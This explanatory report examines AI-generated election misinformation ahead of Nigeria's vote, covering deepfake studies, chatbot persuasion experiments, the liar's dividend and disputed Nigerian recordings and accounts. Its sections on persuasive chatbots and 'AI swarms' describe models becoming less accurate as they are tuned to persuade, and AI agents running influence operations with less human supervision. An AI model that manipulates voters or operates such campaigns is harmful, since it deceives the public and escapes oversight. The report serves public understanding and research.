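- explaining weaknesses and safeguards to voters in advance
- closer work with fact-checkers, researchers and platforms
- long-term investment in media literacy

This is close to what SBM wanted, but the plan had no published deadlines, and INEC was still waiting for the government to release all of its election funds. Arise News reported that INEC was also considering a mock presidential election to test its systems. The rapid-response team matters most for the fakes Amupitan described in December. It would need staff on duty through the night before the vote, authority to issue a denial without waiting for the full commission, and recordings ready in the main languages.

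SBM sells intelligence and, as Balogun reported, sees a possible market in fighting AI misinformation, so it may have a commercial interest in some of its recommendations. That doesn't make them wrong, but the cheapest measures, such as staffing a phone line and warning voters in advance, need little new technology.

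## What AI-made content does to votes and to trust

A fake can affect an election without changing anyone's vote, by changing what people talk about or making them doubt genuine evidence. According to TechCabal, SBM concedes that there is little evidence of AI-generated content changing votes by itself. But such an effect is hard to study, because a voter sees thousands of messages during a campaign and nobody can rerun the election with one of them removed.

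### The election deepfakes of 2024

Many countries voted in 2024, when AI tools for making pictures and cloning voices were already cheap. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, examined all 78 uses of AI in that year's elections that WIRED magazine had collected. They reported in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that 39 showed no intent to deceive. Many of these were open attempts to improve campaign material, for instance by translating a speech into a language the candidate doesn't speak. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) suggests a reason for this openness: influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious because hiding it could bring lawsuits or damage their reputations.

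Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making similar content without AI, such as by hiring a voice actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the 39 deceptive cases. They also cited counts by fact-checkers, who found conventional fakes seven times as often as AI fakes in the United States and over 20 times as often in Bangladesh. Nigeria's recycled rally videos are another example of conventional fakes.

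Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that demand for falsehoods matters more than supply. People accept and share claims that fit what they already think, so extra fakes mostly reach partisans who need no convincing.

That is a good argument against expecting AI to transform elections, but the review didn't measure how any of the 78 items affected voters, and it covered only cases that journalists had noticed. A few hundred dollars is also a real obstacle for a teenager or a poor candidate for a state assembly, even if a presidential campaign can easily afford it. Kapoor and Narayanan said their analysis may fit best where rival parties are about equally able to reach voters, which isn't true of many Nigerian contests.

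### Chatbots that argue with voters

Experiments with chatbots provide much stronger evidence that AI can change political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with one of 19 AI models that the researchers had told to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

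The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved average agreement by 11.8 points compared with the control group. In a follow-up to the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month.

Models were more persuasive when told to provide facts and evidence than when told to use stories or moral appeals. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so a chatbot built to persuade would probably spread some misinformation even if nobody asked it to lie.

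*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of candidates before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. These effects are larger than those researchers usually find for video adverts. The conversations had only three to five rounds, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to a summary of the study.

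Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect in a real campaign is uncertain. It could be smaller, because most people can ignore a political chatbot, or larger, if they mistook the chatbot for a person.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested AI models against people at persuasion. It recruited ordinary members of the public, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The AI beat the debaters, even though they chose the issues, had time to prepare and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The researchers later used the same AI to coach 43 of the debaters.

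| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 to 14 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI and shortened its messages, it only tied with the coached debaters. AI can also influence what people do, not just how they answer a questionnaire. In another experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to a charity.

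### Why a forwarded clip is different

None of these results applies directly to a fake like the Tinubu recording. The three voice notes last 68 seconds in total and can't reply to anyone. A chatbot can find out why a voter supports a candidate, respond to that reason and then answer the next objection. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 factual claims per conversation, far more than would fit in a short voice note.

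AI can also persuade people without a conversation. Some participants in the 2025 British experiments only read a 200-word argument written by AI. Talking to the same models was 41% to 52% more persuasive, which implies that the written argument alone moved opinion by about 7 points. But these participants were paid and had agreed to read an argument about a policy. Someone who receives a forwarded clip may not open it, and if they do, they must first decide whether it is real.

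An argument gives reasons to change an opinion, while a fake makes a false claim, such as that the president has admitted prolonging violence for money. Someone who already dislikes the president may believe it at once, but would not have voted for him anyway. A supporter who believed it would have more reason to change their vote, but supporters are also more likely to dismiss the clip as fake. In the WhatsApp experiments described earlier, people who received less media for several weeks saw fewer rumours but held much the same beliefs.

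A Nigerian campaign could run persuasive chatbots on WhatsApp, and it wouldn't need the most expensive models. Hackenburg and colleagues raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9 by having a second model pick its most persuasive replies. The campaign would need voters willing to chat for several minutes, and the chatbots would be less persuasive in languages they handle badly. SBM's survey asked about AI-generated misinformation, which people are likely to associate with fake videos and recordings. A polite chatbot that gives mostly true reasons to vote for someone might change more minds than those fakes.

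### Changing the subject

*Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, who study online deception at Clemson University in the United States. Linvill and Warren had measured how much Storm-1516, a Russian disinformation campaign, changed what people discussed. The campaign invented stories about luxury purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife, including a villa in Egypt and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. It used influencers to introduce the stories to people likely to believe them and pass them on.

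The stories were unusually easy to track because each had a distinctive keyword. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before, for example, and nobody could repeat that story without the brand name. For 11 stories over about a year and a half, the researchers measured what share of X posts mentioning Zelenskyy also contained the story's keyword, before and after the story appeared. In the week after a story's release, an average of about 8% of posts about Zelenskyy were about that story.

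The 8% doesn't measure how many people believed the stories, because a post mocking the Cartier claim contains the same words as one spreading it. The researchers also chose well-documented stories, and lies that attracted no attention were probably documented less. Even so, a campaign that can capture 8% of the conversation about a wartime president has succeeded in drawing attention, whether or not it changed any opinions.

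Clemson University's *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian ‘narrative laundering’* reports that one of these stories, the Cartier one, appeared on the website of The Nation, a Nigerian newspaper. An invented story looks more credible to readers elsewhere once a real newspaper has published it.

A similar effect in a Nigerian campaign could extend well beyond X's users. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) points out that Africans who are online include many of the journalists, politicians, teachers and religious leaders who decide what others discuss. Observers may also mistake a noisy argument on X for national opinion.

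The dispute over who had shared the Tinubu recording may be a small example, since it probably drew attention away from his real promise on electricity. Nobody has measured this. Researchers could use the Clemson method to count posts on X that mention Tinubu and a voice note, but not messages in private WhatsApp groups.

### Evidence from recent elections

On 3 December 2024, four days before Ghana's presidential election, a Facebook video featured a "leaked" recording of Vice President Mahamudu Bawumia calling Ghanaians gullible. The American fact-checking site PolitiFact found that the voice didn't match Bawumia's natural way of speaking. Bawumia, the governing party's candidate, lost the election, but the recording is a poor explanation for his defeat because it was released so late and Ghana had been through a severe economic crisis.

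African governments have also run online campaigns. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on accounts that were linked to Uganda's government and posed as independent users during the 2021 election. Facebook suspended the accounts, and Ugandans then lost access to Facebook. The paper also cites a 2024 report on a network in Rwanda that used AI to post pro-government messages on X.

The paper is mainly about a more advanced threat, which Schroeder and colleagues call an AI swarm. This is a group of AI agents that keep separate identities, share a goal, divide up the work and adapt their tactics to how people respond. As of October 2026, they saw "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying accounts, local knowledge and judgement while AI produces and translates the messages.

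They distinguish four levels of AI use:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary messages.
2. People direct a set of invented personas that post coordinated messages.
3. AI agents adjust messages and targets themselves, with less supervision.
4. AI agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

The confirmed Nigerian fakes require only the first level. The second level would be an obvious next step for an operator who already runs many accounts from a phone farm.

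Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI still performs unevenly in African languages, and that grammatical text isn't necessarily persuasive to people who know the local politics. This weakens SBM's claim that convincing content in Nigerian languages is easy to produce. But AI's uneven performance in these languages also makes automatic moderation and fact-checking less effective, and a forger can hire a native speaker to correct the text.

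Outside Africa, the Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 has been one of the busiest operations. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports accusations that it interfered in elections in the United States, Germany and Hungary. According to NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, it uses AI personas, forged documents and websites that imitate news outlets. YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026) reports that in October 2026, the day after early voting opened in Texas, AI-generated videos falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of sexual assault. The former student at the centre of the story said the videos were fake. YAC News is a small site, but the timing it describes is plausible, because voters who see a late fake may vote before they see the correction.

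These cases show that operators consider AI fakes worth making, but not that a fake changed an election result. Losing candidates have an incentive to claim that one did.

### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording or post as fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron described it in 2019. The excuse becomes more believable as people learn about deepfakes, so public warnings about AI can help a dishonest politician.

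The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real politician making an embarrassing remark. Some then saw a reply, written by the researchers, in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents.

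When participants had only read about the remark, both false replies raised support for the politician, by roughly 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations in the two experiments that compared text with video. In one of these experiments, about 44% of participants who saw no reply said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false reply. When participants had watched the remark on video, the false replies raised support in only one of four tests. The false replies didn't generally reduce trust in the media. A further experiment suggested that a fact-check could cancel the politician's gain.

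People may have become more willing to doubt video since then. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring their words, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for those who read the apology. They were also more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video.

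The 1.2-point gap probably overstates the benefit of lying, because an apology confirms that the politician did something wrong. The experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent. In an additional analysis, Grohmann and colleagues attributed only 0.20 of the 1.2 points to participants' doubts about the video itself. Most participants were students, and they had no stake in American state politics.

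Neither team tested a voice recording without pictures, the form that matters most on WhatsApp. Voice notes may be easier to disown than video because they show no recognisable face or place. Senator Oshiomhole wrongly blamed AI for a genuine video. Two larger Nigerian disputes remain unresolved, so it isn't clear whether either is a case of the liar's dividend.

### The recording attributed to Obi and Oyedepo

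On 1 April 2023, five weeks after the presidential vote, the news site Peoples Gazette published what it said was a phone call between Peter Obi and Bishop David Oyedepo, the founder of one of Nigeria's largest churches. A voice that sounds like Obi's asks Oyedepo to rally Christian voters and says, "This is a religious war." The recording had more than 10.3 million views on Twitter by 10 April, according to BusinessDay. That is about 77 times the audience recorded for the AI image of Obi with Abacha.

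Obi's campaign gave three incompatible explanations of the recorded call. According to TheCable's *LP campaign*, spokesman Kenneth Okonkwo treated the call as authentic and accused opponents of twisting its meaning. Obi's media aide said someone had edited it out of context. The head of the campaign's media office and its chief spokesman called it a deepfake. Obi then said the recording was fake, and his lawyers threatened to sue Peoples Gazette.

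The ICIR's *Obi’s camp in disarray over alleged phone conversation* reports that the detection tool Deepware found no alteration in the recording, though ICIR noted doubts about how well the tool works. Some listeners asked why the voice placed Obi in Onitsha and not in Agulu, his home town, but ICIR found that he had been in Onitsha two days before the election. Others thought it odd that the recording began before Oyedepo answered. Oyedepo told his congregation that he had never campaigned or spoken on anyone's behalf.

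PRNigeria (2023) took the voice to be Obi's in a fact-check. Festus Keyamo also declared the recording authentic, according to Leadership, but as a spokesman for Tinubu's campaign he was not neutral.

Okonkwo's first response and the Onitsha detail support the recording's authenticity, but Okonkwo may have spoken before asking Obi, and a forger could have learned where Obi was. Deepware's result doesn't rule out the media aide's explanation, because such tools can miss ordinary edits. A court might have examined the original file, but the case was never brought. In September 2025, Obi's ally Tanko Yunusa said that Obi had only reserved his legal options and that avoiding years in court "does not equate to guilt" (Peoples Gazette, 2025).

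Obi is a candidate again, and voters can believe the recording is genuine or fake, whichever suits them. If it is genuine, the deepfake claim helped him escape some of the blame for what he said. If it is fake, he has spent more than three years answering for something he never said.

### The X account attributed to INEC's chairman

In April 2026, screenshots spread that seemed to show an X account in the name of INEC chairman Joash Amupitan taking sides in the 2023 elections, when he was still a university professor. An APC official had posted about the party's success at polling units in a mainly Igbo part of Lagos, and the account had apparently replied, "victory is sure".

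INEC responded on 10 April that the claim was a total fabrication and that Amupitan had no personal account on X. It then hired cybersecurity experts. *Forensic Report Clears INEC Chairman Of Alleged Partisan X Post* (Idakwo, 2026) reports that the experts concluded that the posts were fabricated and that the account was impersonating Amupitan. They also found at least seven Facebook and Instagram accounts impersonating him.

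Two newsrooms reported contrary evidence. The ICIR's *Digital footprints link INEC Chairman to pro-APC X account*, first published by its fact-checking arm FactCheckHub, describes an attempt to start X's account recovery process. X displayed partly hidden contact details that closely resembled a phone number and two email addresses linked to Amupitan. Peoples Gazette's *Joash Amupitan lied, digital footprint confirms INEC boss was pro-Tinubu, APC campaigner* (2026) traced one of the email addresses to a phone number also linked to a payment account in his name. INEC's spokesman told the site the commission stood by its statement.

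| Evidence | Reported by | What it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply's timestamp is 13 minutes earlier than the post it answers | INEC's experts | Someone forged the screenshot | Doesn't show who owned the account |
| The Internet Archive has no record of the account before April 2026 | INEC's experts | The account is new, or had a different name | The archive misses many small accounts |
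| Recovery details resemble Amupitan's | ICIR | The account has a link to him | Some characters are hidden, and only X's records could prove ownership |
| An email address leads to a phone number in his name | Peoples Gazette | The email address is his | Doesn't show who wrote the reply |

INEC's strongest evidence is about whether the screenshot is real, while the newsrooms' evidence is about whether the account was Amupitan's. A forger could have invented a reply from an account that really was his, or an impersonator could have used his published contact details. On 10 April someone changed the account's name, locked it and labelled it a parody, but either a genuine owner trying to hide or an impersonator afraid of being caught might have done that.

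INEC also chose and hired the experts who cleared its chairman. ICIR was more careful than the Gazette's headline, saying proof would require login histories, internet addresses and device records from X. It also warned readers not to rely on X's chatbot, Grok, which had attributed the account to Amupitan and dated it to September 2022. If X gave its records to an investigator whom both INEC and the opposition accepted, the investigator could probably determine whether the account was Amupitan's.

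The dispute matters whoever is right, because Amupitan heads the body that will declare the presidential result. In its statement, INEC mentioned deepfakes and threatened to prosecute those responsible. People who trust INEC may accept the statement, but those who don't may see an official using AI as an excuse. Nothing shows that the dispute caused the fall in confidence that Yiaga found in September.

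### A close or disputed result

In a close or contested Nigerian election, lost trust in genuine evidence would probably matter more than votes changed by AI. In 2023 Tinubu beat Atiku by about 1.8 million votes. To reverse that, about 905,000 of Tinubu's 8.8 million voters would have had to switch to Atiku. If one chatbot conversation in ten changed a vote, a campaign would have needed about nine million conversations with Tinubu's voters, which is more than he had voters. That rate is generous even by the standard of the Canadian and Polish experiments. A forwarded clip would probably persuade far fewer people per viewing.

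If only 100,000 votes separated two candidates, 50,000 people switching sides would produce a tie, and half a million conversations might be enough to persuade that many. In a state assembly race with a margin of a few hundred votes, one false announcement that polling had moved could decide the result by keeping people at home. No experiment has tested a fake of that kind in Nigeria, so its effect could range from negligible to decisive.

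Doubt can do damage after people have voted, even if no fake has fooled anyone. A losing candidate can call a genuine result sheet a forgery, and a winner can dismiss a genuine video of officials altering figures as AI-generated. The American experiments found the liar's dividend mainly for written reports, and much of the evidence in a Nigerian election dispute consists of documents and screenshots.

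Voters already had to deal with suspected fake audio in the 2023 election. A recording attributed to former president Olusegun Obasanjo circulated while INEC was still adding up the presidential results and opposition parties were demanding that it stop. TheCable compared the voice with eight genuine speeches, found that none reached the 80% similarity it required, and judged the recording fake. The presidential result sheets were missing from INEC's portal at the time.

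This judgement is based on experiments in other countries and a few Nigerian cases, not on a measured effect in Nigeria. Courts and party agents can also examine original files and paper result sheets, but this does more to protect the legal outcome than to make the public accept it. If uploads fail again in January, each side will find it easier to dismiss the other's evidence as AI-generated.
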